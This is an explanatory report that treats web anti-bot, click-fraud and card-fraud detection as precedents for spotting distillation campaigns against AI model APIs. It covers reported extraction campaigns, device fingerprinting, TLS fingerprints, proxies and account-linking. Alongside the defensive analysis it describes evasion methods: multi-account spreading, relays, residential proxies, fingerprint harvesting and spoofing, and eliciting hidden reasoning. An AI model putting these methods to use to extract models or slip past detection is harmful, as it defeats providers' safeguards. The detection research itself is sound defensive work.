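# Bot mitigation, anti-scraping and fraud analytics as precedents for detecting extraction through AI model APIs

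## The detection problem that AI providers share with websites, advertisers and banks

A model API lets software send prompts to an AI model and receive its answers. The company that built the model runs it on its own servers and sells access, usually at a price per unit of text. A developer opens an account, provides a payment method and receives a secret key, which the developer's program attaches to every request. That program might be a customer-service chatbot or a script that sorts ten thousand insurance claims overnight. The customer receives the text that the model generates, but never the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced.

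Developers can use that text to train another model. In distillation, they send a large set of prompts to a strong "teacher" model and train a weaker "student" model to give similar answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, contrasts this authorised use with hostile distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026). Engineers with full access to the teacher can train the student on the teacher's internal states as well as its text, whereas an outsider has only the text. The quality of the outsider's student depends partly on the computing power available for training and partly on how many answers the outsider can obtain, so hostile distillation requires a large number of answers.

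Extraction means collecting a model's answers in bulk, without permission, to reproduce its abilities in another model. A campaign is one operator's extraction effort, usually spread over many accounts.

The attraction is mostly cost. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in April 2026 that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Chinese developers also have less computing power than their American rivals, a deficit that CNAS, in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), attributes to export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. (CNAS is a Washington think tank.)

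Some model outputs are more valuable than others. Modern models write out intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and providers usually show customers only a summary of it. OpenAI tested the value of the hidden reasoning in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026. It trained copies of one base model, some on a teacher model's exact reasoning and others on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copies trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, accepts the finding but objects to OpenAI using it to justify hiding the reasoning, because paying customers use that reasoning to notice when an automated process goes wrong.

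### The reported campaigns

As early as 2024, Microsoft security researchers saw people with alleged links to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to the online law and policy journal Just Security. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accused three Chinese labs of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

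The numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges, the largest campaign it had measured, in its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report also gives 23 million exchanges for Moonshot over the same months and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

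Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The whole campaign used more accounts, in two main pools, the first of which held nearly 5,000. When Anthropic banned the first pool, the traffic moved quickly to the second.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded requests from users of its own Kimi models to Claude, showed those users Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan.

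OpenAI described a third pattern on 30 September 2026 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The company first saw slight activity in early July. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one extraction pattern, and that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. The operators got the model to reproduce reasoning that OpenAI keeps encrypted, without breaking the encryption or entering a database. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

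Daily volume per account, calculated from the reported figures, varies widely across these campaigns. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's disclosure and the others from Anthropic's September report.

| Reported activity | Volume | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | nearly 3 million exchanges | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 850 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), extraction of reasoning | 770,609 exchanges | 273 | 10 days | about 280 |
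| Xiaomi | over 400,000 exchanges | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | almost 300,000 requests | 5,380 | 10 days | 5 to 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 16,000 prompts | 4,000 | 2 days | 2 |

An account that sends 850 requests a day resembles a small business with a busy product. One that sends two a day is less active than many casual chatbot users. A cap on each account's usage might slow the Alibaba campaign, but a cap low enough to affect the one against OpenAI would also stop most honest customers. These averages are rough because they hide uneven use within a campaign and count only the accounts that the provider found.

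The operators reach the models by several routes, which the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI described in a joint advisory of September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and say the activity began by late 2024 at the latest. Some requests go to the provider's own API. Others go through cloud platforms, or through aggregators that offer many companies' models in one place and automatically obscure who the user is. Companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. Requests also go through relays, which are resellers that forward many customers' requests to a model through accounts they control. The agencies call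 them "transfer stations", the Chinese market's own name for them. Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell access in China, so relays also have many ordinary customers. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own relay behind a shell company.

This account comes entirely from the accusers. The three labs that Anthropic named in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China rejected the American claims in July, insisting that its AI sector had progressed independently (*Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, The News International, 2026), and again after the agencies' advisory (*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, ABC News, 2026). Independent researchers have also criticized the evidence as thin, at least for the claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model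 (*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen, 2026).

The request totals are probably more reliable than the identification of the labs responsible. A provider can count requests in its own logs, but it has to infer who was behind them. Anthropic says it relied on network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure details and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies, but it did not publish the underlying records. OpenAI tied a "core cluster" of the campaign it reported to people working on behalf of Moonshot but, as Johnson points out, cited no technical evidence for this. Both companies compete with the labs they accuse, and Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls.

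### Scraping, click fraud and card fraud

Website owners have dealt for decades with scraping, the automated collection of data from their pages. The scraper may be a competitor copying prices or a firm gathering text to resell. The site's owner pays for the extra server capacity and loses control of material that cost money to assemble. The owner sees page requests, each with a network address, a time and some attributes of the browser and device. Most visitors have no account, so the owner has to judge from these traces whether each request comes from a person or a program. Many owners pay for a commercial anti-bot service that makes this judgement for them.

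In online advertising, the abuse is false activity rather than copying. An advertiser commonly pays an advertising network for each click on an ad, and the network shares that money with the site that showed the ad. A dishonest site owner can earn money by having programs or hired people click on the ads. A competitor can do the same to exhaust the advertiser's budget. The advertiser loses money first, and the network loses later if advertisers stop trusting its bills. The network sees the click, the device and the page, and it can often see whether clicks from a given site ever lead to a purchase, which is more useful.

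Card fraud usually starts when a criminal buys something with stolen card details. The cardholder notices and disputes the payment, and the card issuer reverses it, which is called a chargeback. The merchant or the issuer bears the loss, depending on the kind of payment. The issuer sees the amount, merchant and time, and can compare them with years of the cardholder's habits. An online merchant sees the device and the delivery address. Both also learn, often weeks later, that a particular payment was fraudulent, while websites rarely get such clear confirmation about a visitor.

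### Signals, score, action, feedback

Websites, advertisers, banks and AI providers detect abuse through much the same process, which begins with signals, or observations that might separate abuse from honest use. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend several for AI companies: heavy usage relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that go straight to their maximum allowance, and throughput on the scale of a large enterprise. Signals can also describe groups of accounts. Anthropic noticed DeepSeek's accounts partly because they shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.

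A rule or a statistical model then combines the signals into a score, and the defender chooses a threshold above which to act. Choosing it is hard because abuse is usually rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 accounts in 100,000 belong to campaigns, a base rate of 0.1 per cent. A detector catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest accounts, which is its false positive rate. It therefore flags 999 honest accounts along with the 90 abusive ones, so its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, is about 8 per cent. A provider that banned every flagged account would lose about eleven honest customers for each abuser. Toner (2026) made the more general point in testimony to the US Senate that AI companies have to trade the prevention of misuse against easy access to their products.

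Instead of banning a client, a defender may slow it down, ask for proof of identity or, as the agencies suggest for suspected extraction, subtly alter the answers to make them less useful as training data. Even so, OpenAI has removed thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of linked accounts in a week, according to 新智元.

Feedback comes last. It is the information about which decisions were right, and it lets the defender correct the score and move the threshold. In payments it arrives as chargebacks, while AI providers get it mostly from complaints. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), published by 机器之心, another Chinese technology outlet, describes a security researcher who lost an OpenAI account for "Cyber Abuse" after doing reverse engineering and got it back with an apology 11 days later. Such an appeal can reveal a false positive, but not a campaign that the detector missed.

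### What is different about a model API

Three features of model APIs could stop a method from the older fields from working there, or at least change what it can do.

Anti-bot services distinguish programs from people, but this doesn't help detect abuse on an API, where honest customers also use programs. The provider has to distinguish programs by their purpose, and the text of a single request may not help much. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every extraction method in its brief also has benign uses. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning, which any analytics firm might send. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Even this pattern can resemble benign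 coordination, in which honest accounts behave similarly, for example because colleagues run the same script. Distinguishing people from programs is more useful for chat subscriptions, which companies price for human use.

Customers of an API are also authenticated, and they usually pay. An AI provider therefore holds an account, a key, a payment method and the content of each request, whereas most of a website's visitors are anonymous to its owner. Banks' methods can work on such records, and providers have begun to use them. In early November 2026 OpenAI started to limit how many paid accounts one device or payment card may hold, according to 机器之心. But if an extraction campaign pays with valid cards, no cardholder complains, and the provider earns revenue from the abuse until it notices. Some operators do use stolen cards, or API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and the usual defenses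 against card fraud and stolen credentials apply to them. A provider also cannot tell from an authenticated account who is really sending the requests. In February Anthropic described one relay network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction with unrelated customers' requests.

Finally, the harm occurs out of the provider's sight, on another company's computers, when a student model trains on the answers. The provider may learn of it only when that company releases a model, if ever. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch. Anthropic called this visibility unprecedented. Providers usually receive nothing equivalent to a chargeback, so they have no independent list of guilty accounts to check their detectors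 against. Some of the harm involves no account that the extracting lab controls. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, and it did not need to prompt Claude to get those records.

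## Recognising automated clients by device and behaviour

An anti-bot service judges a website's visitors mainly by their devices and software. It combines device, software or behaviour attributes into a fingerprint that helps it recognise a client, and it looks for signs that a program is in control. An AI provider can do the same where people open accounts through web pages or use its models through chat apps.

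### How an anti-bot service decides

When a browser opens a protected page, it downloads and runs a script that reads the browser's attributes and sends them to the anti-bot service. The website's server separately reports what the visitor does, such as viewing pages or trying to log in, and the service combines both into a risk score. Amin Azad, Starov and colleagues pieced this process together from the designs of 15 commercial services in *Web Runner 2049* (2020). Some services pass the raw score to the website's owner, who chooses the threshold for blocking. Others return a verdict of allow, challenge or block. Some handle everything themselves, so an owner who notices a false positive has to contact customer support.

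The script typically reads the screen size, fonts, language, time zone and number of processor cores. It may also make the browser draw a hidden image, because the result varies slightly with the graphics hardware and software. Some attributes reveal automation directly. Developers control browsers with automation frameworks, often to test websites, and these frameworks leave traces that an ordinary browser lacks. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, scanned 10,000 of the most popular websites and found that 46 per cent checked for such traces. The most common check concerns the navigator.webdriver property, which a browser sets when a program controls it. They observed 34 per cent of sites reading this property.

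A server can also learn about a client from the handshake that opens each connection under TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Before encryption starts, the client sends a ClientHello message, which lists the TLS versions, encryption methods and optional extensions it supports. Browsers and programming libraries send different lists, and a method called JA4 condenses each list into a short code that the server can compare with known ones. A Python script that gives its name as "Chrome" will still have a handshake that looks like Python's.

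Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026), in *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, consider JA4 strong against such scripts, even if they also switch network addresses, but nearly useless against a program that drives a real copy of Chrome, because the handshake then comes from Chrome. Specialised tools can also imitate a browser's handshake. JA4 therefore identifies the software, but not the person or purpose behind it. Their classifier separated bad bots from benign clients with 98.6 per cent accuracy, but this figure deserves little weight. They labelled a record as a bad bot if its "application" field contained the word "bot", and they also gave the classifier that field as an input, so it could predict the label without using the handshake.

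Scripts can also record behaviour, including pointer movements, typing and scrolling. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared 56 students with seven AI browsing agents, which use a language model to operate a browser on someone's behalf. Both groups booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. A classifier distinguished the agents from the students with an F1 score of 0.82 using only browser attributes and 0.999 using only behaviour. (F1 combines precision with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect.)

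Three agents typed key by key, with average gaps of 1.4 to 9.5 milliseconds, while others pasted their text or filled in the box in one step. The students typed far more slowly and less regularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. The agents also scrolled in jumps. Cloudflare's bot detection, which Wang and colleagues ran for comparison, caught only one of the seven agents.

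However, the classifier had trained on examples of every agent in the test, and developers could make future agents type more like people. Jarad and Bıçakcı know of no published test of mouse or keystroke detection on bots that researchers did not run themselves.

A statistical model then weighs the signals together. *Him of Many Faces* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a study co-written by staff at the security company F5, describes the two models F5 uses. One decides immediately, mostly from what a single request contains, such as its TLS fingerprint and any mouse movement. The other is slower and also uses history, such as the share of a device's past requests that were malicious. Human experts examine cases where the two disagree, and their corrections improve the faster model.

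### Checking whether the attributes fit together

A bot can report false attributes, but its operator then has to keep them consistent. In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted 83 different screen resolutions among bots that visited their test site claiming to run on iPhones. Real iPhones came in only 12 resolutions at the time, so a supposed iPhone with any other resolution was almost certainly something else, even though neither the device name nor the resolution was suspicious alone.

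The same idea works over time. A website can store a cookie, a small piece of data, in a visitor's browser and recognise the browser when it returns. If the browser reports four processor cores on Monday and six on Tuesday, someone has probably altered the report. A service can also compare the browser's time zone with the location of its network address. One seller of bot traffic promised visitors from Europe, and 99.83 per cent of its requests came from European addresses, but only 56 per cent of the browsers reported a matching time zone.

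A bot's attempts to hide can make it easier to detect. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested browsing agents whose developers offer a "stealth" mode. One agent's stealth mode produced combinations of attributes that human visitors rarely have, and two anti-bot tools that had let the normal version through blocked the stealth version.

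Writing consistency rules by hand is slow because a fingerprint contains dozens of attributes. Venugopalan and colleagues automated part of the work. They sorted attributes into groups, such as those that describe the screen, and counted how many values of one attribute appeared with each value of another. An unusually high count suggested a likely inconsistency, because careless imitations of a device produce more combinations than real devices of that type. The researchers then picked out the impossible combinations and turned them into filter rules.

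### Advertised and measured accuracy

Venugopalan and colleagues tested two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, on traffic they knew was automated. From September to November 2023, they paid 20 bot services found on an underground marketplace to send visitors to a test site. The sellers advertised their traffic as real and natural. The researchers gave each seller its own secret web address so they could trace every request to its seller. Both detectors evaluated the 507,080 requests the site received.

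| | DataDome | BotD |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy that the vendor advertises | 99% | 99.5% |
| Share of bought requests detected | 55.44% | 47.07% |
| Share detected with consistency rules added | 76.88% | 70.86% |
| Share still undetected | 23.12% | 29.14% |

Before the researchers added their rules, DataDome missed 44.56 per cent of the requests and BotD missed 52.93 per cent. The paper's abstract swaps these two rates, but the detection rates in the body of the paper confirm the order given here. The paper also reports that the rules reduced missed requests by 48.11 per cent for DataDome and 44.95 per cent for BotD, which is arithmetically possible only with the body's figures.

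Nearly all the improvement came from comparing attributes within a single request. Comparisons over time, used alone, raised DataDome's detection rate by only about one percentage point. The rules still worked well when the researchers derived them from 80 per cent of the requests and tested them on the rest, but both sets of requests came from the same 20 sellers, and a new seller's bots might make different mistakes.

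The vendors' advertised accuracy figures could be correct despite the gap between them and the measured results, because a vendor's average may include a lot of traffic that is easy to classify, while these sellers specialise in passing as human. The results on bought traffic are a better guide for a defender with determined opponents, but the averages don't show how widely results varied between sellers. DataDome missed less than 3 per cent of one seller's requests and 97 per cent of another's, and BotD missed every request from three sellers.

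Venugopalan and colleagues also checked how often their rules flagged real people, by sharing a separate web address with students at their university. The rules correctly passed 96.84 per cent of 2,206 requests and wrongly flagged about 70, a false positive rate of 3.16 per cent. DataDome advertises a rate of 0.01 per cent. The researchers suspect that some students were experimenting with tools that disguise a browser. In a separate test, the rules flagged every request from Tor, a browser that hides its user's location.

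A false positive rate of 3.16 per cent may be tolerable on a website but not at an AI provider. Suppose a detector catches 77 per cent of abusive requests and wrongly flags 3.16 per cent of honest ones. On a site where bots send half the requests, which is close to some industry estimates for the whole web, about 96 per cent of flagged requests would be automated. At an AI provider where only one request in a thousand was abusive, about 2 per cent of flagged requests would be abusive.

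### Other evaluations

Amin Azad and colleagues reported these weaknesses in 2020, after sending their own bots to test sites and to real customers of anti-bot services. More than 75 per cent of protected sites stopped basic bots, but bots built on browsers that people seldom automate got past as many as 82 per cent. On the team's test site, one service let every scraping bot copy all 1,000 pages it tried to copy.

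Missing data was weak evidence of abuse even on the web. Simple programs that could not run the fingerprinting script sometimes did better than PhantomJS, an older automated browser that abusers had used heavily. The researchers suspect that the services tolerated a few such requests because some honest visitors block scripts.

Wu and colleagues studied a much larger dataset of 36 billion requests that 14 commercial websites received between January and June 2021. F5's system classified 42.5 per cent of them as bots or fraud. Only 1.6 per cent of distinct fingerprints appeared in both malicious and benign traffic. Scrapers tended to change their fingerprints often and at random, while fraudsters tended to imitate those of real customers.

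The study has no independent labels, so the 1.6 per cent figure may overstate how well fingerprints separate the groups. F5's system uses device and connection attributes to decide which traffic is malicious, so some of the separation is built in. The fingerprint of a bot that evaded the system would count as benign.

More recent work shows that many websites collect better evidence of automation than they act on. Gundelach and colleagues visited their 10,000 sites in February and March 2026 with four browser configurations. Chromium, the browser on which Chrome is built, was blocked on 15.2 per cent of sites when it ran "headless" (without a visible window), compared with 6.8 to 7.2 per cent for the other configurations. The researchers attributed 82 per cent of all blocks to bot detection. Yet three quarters of the sites that blocked only headless Chromium did so because of its request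 headers, the short pieces of text a client sends to describe itself. These figures count only explicit refusals of visits from one European location, and some sites may have served altered pages instead.

AI agents have made automated clients harder to recognise. Fayolle and colleagues built nine protected test sites and tried 12 tools on them, including six browsing agents. The defences included Cloudflare's free products and two kinds of CAPTCHA. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, passed all of them, as did Claude for Chrome with one of the two models tested. When used alone, Cloudflare's bot-blocking setting also admitted three simple scraping tools that openly identified themselves, apparently because they connected from a university rather than a data centre.

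Some bot-detection services also try to recognise a returning device. This matters to an AI provider that limits accounts per device, as OpenAI does. For *Understanding Server-side Commercial Fingerprinting*, Luo, Ritter and colleagues (2026) became customers of one such service, Fingerprint Pro, which assigns each visitor an identifier. Simpler systems compute a code from the browser's attributes, and the code changes if any attribute does. Fingerprint Pro sends the attributes to its own server, which also uses cookies and the network address and can tolerate small differences.

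The researchers deleted all cookies and then changed 26 attributes one at a time. For 13 of them, including the screen resolution and the list of fonts, the service still returned the same identifier. Changing the number of processor cores produced a new identifier. Making the browser report itself as a completely different browser also produced a new identifier, but the service warned of tampering. When the researchers left two of the service's cookies in place, the identifier stayed the same even after they changed the browser, operating system and network address together.

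This tolerance can also cause different devices to share an identifier. When Luo and colleagues presented 1,000 different synthetic Mac fingerprints, only 66.7 per cent received an identifier of their own, compared with 76.2 per cent for Windows. The rate among real customers may differ, but a provider that enforced a strict limit per device could penalise unrelated customers who own similar laptops.

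### Fingerprint harvesting

Consistency checks work best against invented fingerprints. A fingerprint copied from a real device passes many of these checks because its attributes are consistent with each other. Fingerprint harvesting is the collection of real users' fingerprints for reuse. A script on a web page records the attributes of a visitor's browser, and a bot later presents them as its own.

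Criminals have already done this on a large scale. Genesis Marketplace sold stolen logins along with the victims' fingerprints and a browser extension that reproduced them, so that a bank or shop would see a familiar device. *Fingerprint harvesting in the bot ecosystem* (Vastel, 2026) reports that the market advertised about 323,000 compromised browser environments. Police have since disrupted it, but Vastel found people on bot forums still willing to pay up to $5 for 1,000 real fingerprints. At that price, an operator with 5,000 accounts could give each one a different fingerprint for $25 in total.

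Vastel's team at Castle, a company that sells bot detection, also examined 678 websites associated with bots or fraud. Fingerprinting scripts ran on 12.5 per cent of them. Many of the scripts were for ordinary analytics or defense, but some collected the particular signals that specific anti-bot products request. The team did not test whether bots that replay these signals get past current detectors.

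Harvesting exploits a more basic weakness, which is that the anti-bot script runs on a computer the bot's operator controls. The operator can change the script's results before they are sent, and the service that receives them can't inspect the device. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this in passing. They ran their experiments with an automated browser that reported false attributes, and they could keep Fingerprint Pro from flagging it as a bot or as tampered with.

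Vastel therefore advises defenders to treat fingerprints as untrusted input. Defenders can vary their scripts to make old recordings less useful, and compare what the client reports with what the server observes. A copied fingerprint may not match the TLS handshake or the location of the network address. Defenders may also notice the same unusual fingerprint on hundreds of accounts, which gives operators a reason to buy many different fingerprints.

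### What remains useful at a model API

Honest customers use programs to send requests to an API, so detecting automation there does not distinguish them from an extraction campaign. The customers' servers have no mouse and run no script from the provider, and their handshakes, like the campaign's, look like those of a programming library.

Providers can still use device fingerprints where customers use a browser or an app, and sign-up is probably the best place to use them. The larger campaigns used thousands of accounts, and a person or a program had to open each one. The provider can check each sign-up for automation, inconsistent device attributes, and a device that has already opened other accounts. Wu and colleagues cite an external review in which F5's system reduced the number of fake accounts by 92 per cent, although they do not name the reviewer. Sign-up checks are less effective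 against accounts that people open by hand and then sell, or that operators create with forged fingerprints.

The web console, where developers create keys and view their bills, gives the provider another chance to see the device. But an operator may need to visit it only once per account, and can then send requests for months without opening a browser.

Device and behaviour signals are more useful in subscription apps, where a program operating the chat window is itself a warning sign. The typing and scrolling differences that Wang and colleagues measured could reveal such a program. But honest subscribers also use browsing agents, and a provider may want to allow some of them. An agent can identify itself with a cryptographic signature, as ChatGPT Agent does. This helps a provider admit agents that cooperate, but it doesn't help detect operators who want to stay hidden, because they will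 not sign.

On the API itself, the provider has to make do with request metadata, the information that accompanies a prompt.

| Metadata | What it suggests | How easily an operator can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name and version of the client | The app or library in use | Very easily, because the client writes this text |
| Which headers appear, and in what order | The library behind the declared name | Fairly easily, by using different software |
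| TLS fingerprint | The software that encrypts the connection | With more effort, by changing that software or imitating another client |
| Network address | The location and type of network | Cheaply, by renting other addresses |
| API key | The account that pays | By opening, buying or stealing another account |

A scraper on a website has to look like a browser, but an extraction campaign on an API can often use the same popular library as thousands of honest customers, unmodified, and so share their TLS fingerprint. Some familiar warning signs are also less useful on an API. Jarad and Bıçakcı describe a missing language preference as a strong sign of automation, but an honest customer's program for sorting insurance claims has little reason to send one.

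Metadata may be more useful for linking accounts than for judging them individually. If 300 supposedly unrelated customers all use the same rare combination of library version, header order and TLS fingerprint, one operator may have copied the same setup to all of them. A sudden change can also suggest that a key has been stolen or shared, for example if it has always been used from one kind of server and then appears on a dozen others. Both patterns can have innocent explanations, such as a popular software package or a company's move to a new cloud provider, so neither would justify a ban without other evidence.

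Fayolle and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a server can learn without a browser script. They trained a classifier to identify the tool behind each visit. It was right 45 per cent of the time using TLS fingerprints alone, 60 per cent using network addresses alone, and 81 per cent using both. Accuracy rose to 93 per cent with browser attributes alone and 99 per cent with everything combined, but an API provider would not have the browser attributes.

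The 81 per cent is probably too optimistic for an API. The researchers left simple scraping tools, the closest equivalent to API clients, out of this test. They also ran the local tools and the human visits on just two computers, and some cloud agents had their own recognisable networks. The classifier identified those cloud agents easily but confused tools that ran on the same local machines. Extraction through a common library, from a common cloud provider, would be more like the confused cases. The test also covered only identifying the software, not the customer's purpose.

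Intermediaries remove still more information. In the same experiment, some scraping tools' requests passed through Cloudflare and reached the test server from Cloudflare's network addresses instead of the tools' own. A relay has a similar effect at a model API, where the handshake and headers describe the relay's software. Hundreds of people with different devices may then look like one client, and an extraction campaign among them will have the same fingerprint as everyone else.

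## Tracing where traffic comes from

Every request reaches a server from an IP address, the number that tells the network where to deliver the reply. A client can give a false browser name, but it can't simply invent an address, because the reply would go elsewhere. To use a different address, it has to send the request through a machine that has that address. Scripts have IP addresses just as browsers do, so a provider can check the address on an API, where most of a browser fingerprint is missing.

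### IP reputation

IP reputation means judging a request by the history and ownership of its address. Some block lists cover individual addresses that have sent spam, attacks or bot traffic, and others cover whole networks. Each large network has an autonomous system number (ASN), which a defender can use to look up whether an address belongs to a home internet provider or to a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services. An online shop has reason to suspect a visitor from a data centre, since few people shop from a rented server. Companies also use location databases, which match addresses to countries, to refuse visitors from places they do not serve.

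Venugopalan and colleagues checked both kinds of list against the bot traffic they bought in late 2023. Lists of individual addresses covered only 15.86 per cent of it, whereas 82.54 per cent came from flagged networks. A website that refused every flagged network would therefore have stopped most of these bots. The two commercial detectors evidently did not do this. Of the requests from flagged networks, 52.93 per cent evaded one detector and 43.17 per cent evaded the other. (The paper names BotD for both figures, apparently by mistake.)

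Being on an address list also seems to have made no difference to whether an address's requests were detected. Requests from 48.1 per cent of the listed addresses got past DataDome, and requests from 68.85 per cent got past BotD. Both figures are higher than the detectors' overall miss rates on the same traffic, although they are percentages of addresses rather than requests.

The researchers suspect that the services avoid network lists because real people use the same networks. Many companies, for example, send their employees' browsing through a security service. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, a paper from 2026, examined one such service for businesses. In 79 per cent of the countries where businesses used it heavily, over 99 per cent of its traffic came from addresses that very many users shared. A website that blocked one of those addresses to stop a single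 bot would also block everyone else using it.

### Residential proxies

A scraper can avoid the data-centre lists by renting a residential proxy, which routes its traffic through home internet connections. The scraper sends a request to the proxy company's server, which forwards it to a phone, computer or television box in someone's home. That device passes it to the website, so the request appears to come from the household's address. Customers can choose which country the address is in and get a new address for every request, according to Chiapponi, Dacier and Thonnard in *Inside Residential IP Proxies*.

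Some households take part knowingly, by installing an app that pays for unused bandwidth. Others install a free app without realising that its developer was paid to include a proxy company's code. Proxy companies also rent addresses from internet providers. Many devices are infected with malware, sometimes before anyone buys them. In *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems*, Santos compared proxy addresses with the security company Bitsight's records of infected machines and found active malware at 15 per cent of the addresses. This is a minimum, because Bitsight detects only infections that try to contact servers under its control.

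Access to residential proxies typically costs about $3 per gigabyte, according to Santos. That is expensive for video, but text uses far less data. Assuming an exchange with a model takes 20 kilobytes, routing 3 million exchanges a day, roughly Alibaba's reported peak, through these proxies would cost about $180 a day. Coding agents send much longer requests, but the proxy bill would probably still be small compared with the price of the model's answers.

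Mi and colleagues published the first comprehensive study of these services in 2019. They had rented access to five providers in 2017 and collected more than 6 million addresses, fewer than the providers' advertising implied. All five relied partly on what security researchers call potentially unwanted programs. Later counts are much higher. Spur, which tracks proxies, told Krebs on Security (2025) that it had seen 250 million addresses in 90 days. IPinfo's *Why 79 Million Proxy IPs Don't Disappear After a Takedown* covers only six providers.

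| Count | Addresses seen | Period | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mi and colleagues | over 6 million | 2017 | 5 providers |
| Chiapponi and colleagues | over 13 million | 110 days in 2022 | 4 providers |
| Spur | 250 million | 90 days to October 2025 | all providers that Spur tracks |
| Santos | 53 million | 55 days in early 2026 | 30 services with weak customer checks |
| IPinfo | nearly 79 million | 90 days | 6 providers |

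The market has clearly grown, but the table exaggerates the number of devices. Internet providers regularly give households new addresses, so one device can appear many times. Santos estimates that a single service has between 10,000 and 2.5 million devices available at once. Services also share supply. In the 2022 data, two of the four companies had more than 60 per cent of their addresses in common.

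The same data shows why limiting requests per address achieves little against these services. Chiapponi and colleagues sent about 22 million requests through the provider Oxylabs, between 22 computers around the world. Overall, 49 per cent of Oxylabs's addresses appeared more than once, but the figure was about 16 per cent at any one server and 1.5 per cent between one client and one server. A website that keeps its own block list will rarely see a listed address again, although websites that pooled their lists would do better. They would have to act quickly, because 89.7 per cent of the residential addresses that the security company GreyNoise saw in malicious use stayed active for less than a month, according to figures reposted by Fixed Intel.

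The household still uses its connection while the proxy company rents it out, so a website that blocks the address may also block the people who live there. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) warns device owners about this. Businesses are affected too. Sundvall and Brunsdon report that in 2026 more than 65 per cent of cloud customers of Infoblox, a network security company, had devices that looked up domains used to reach or run residential proxy networks.

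This makes defenders cautious. Amadeus, a travel technology firm, calculates fares for airline websites, and each search uses computing power whether or not anyone books. In February 2022 its anti-bot product classified 41 per cent of attempted connections as bots. *An industrial perspective on web scraping characteristics and open issues*, by Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues, reports that 12 per cent of the traffic Amadeus blocked over 30 days came from internet providers that mainly serve homes. The true share of scraping through homes was probably higher, because Amadeus aims for no false positives and blocks a home address only when it is very confident that the traffic comes from a bot.

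### Action against the proxy networks

In late January 2026, Google removed the domains of IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks, and said this cut the number of devices available to the network's operators by millions, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that Google had seen more than 550 threat groups using IPIDEA's addresses in one week that month.

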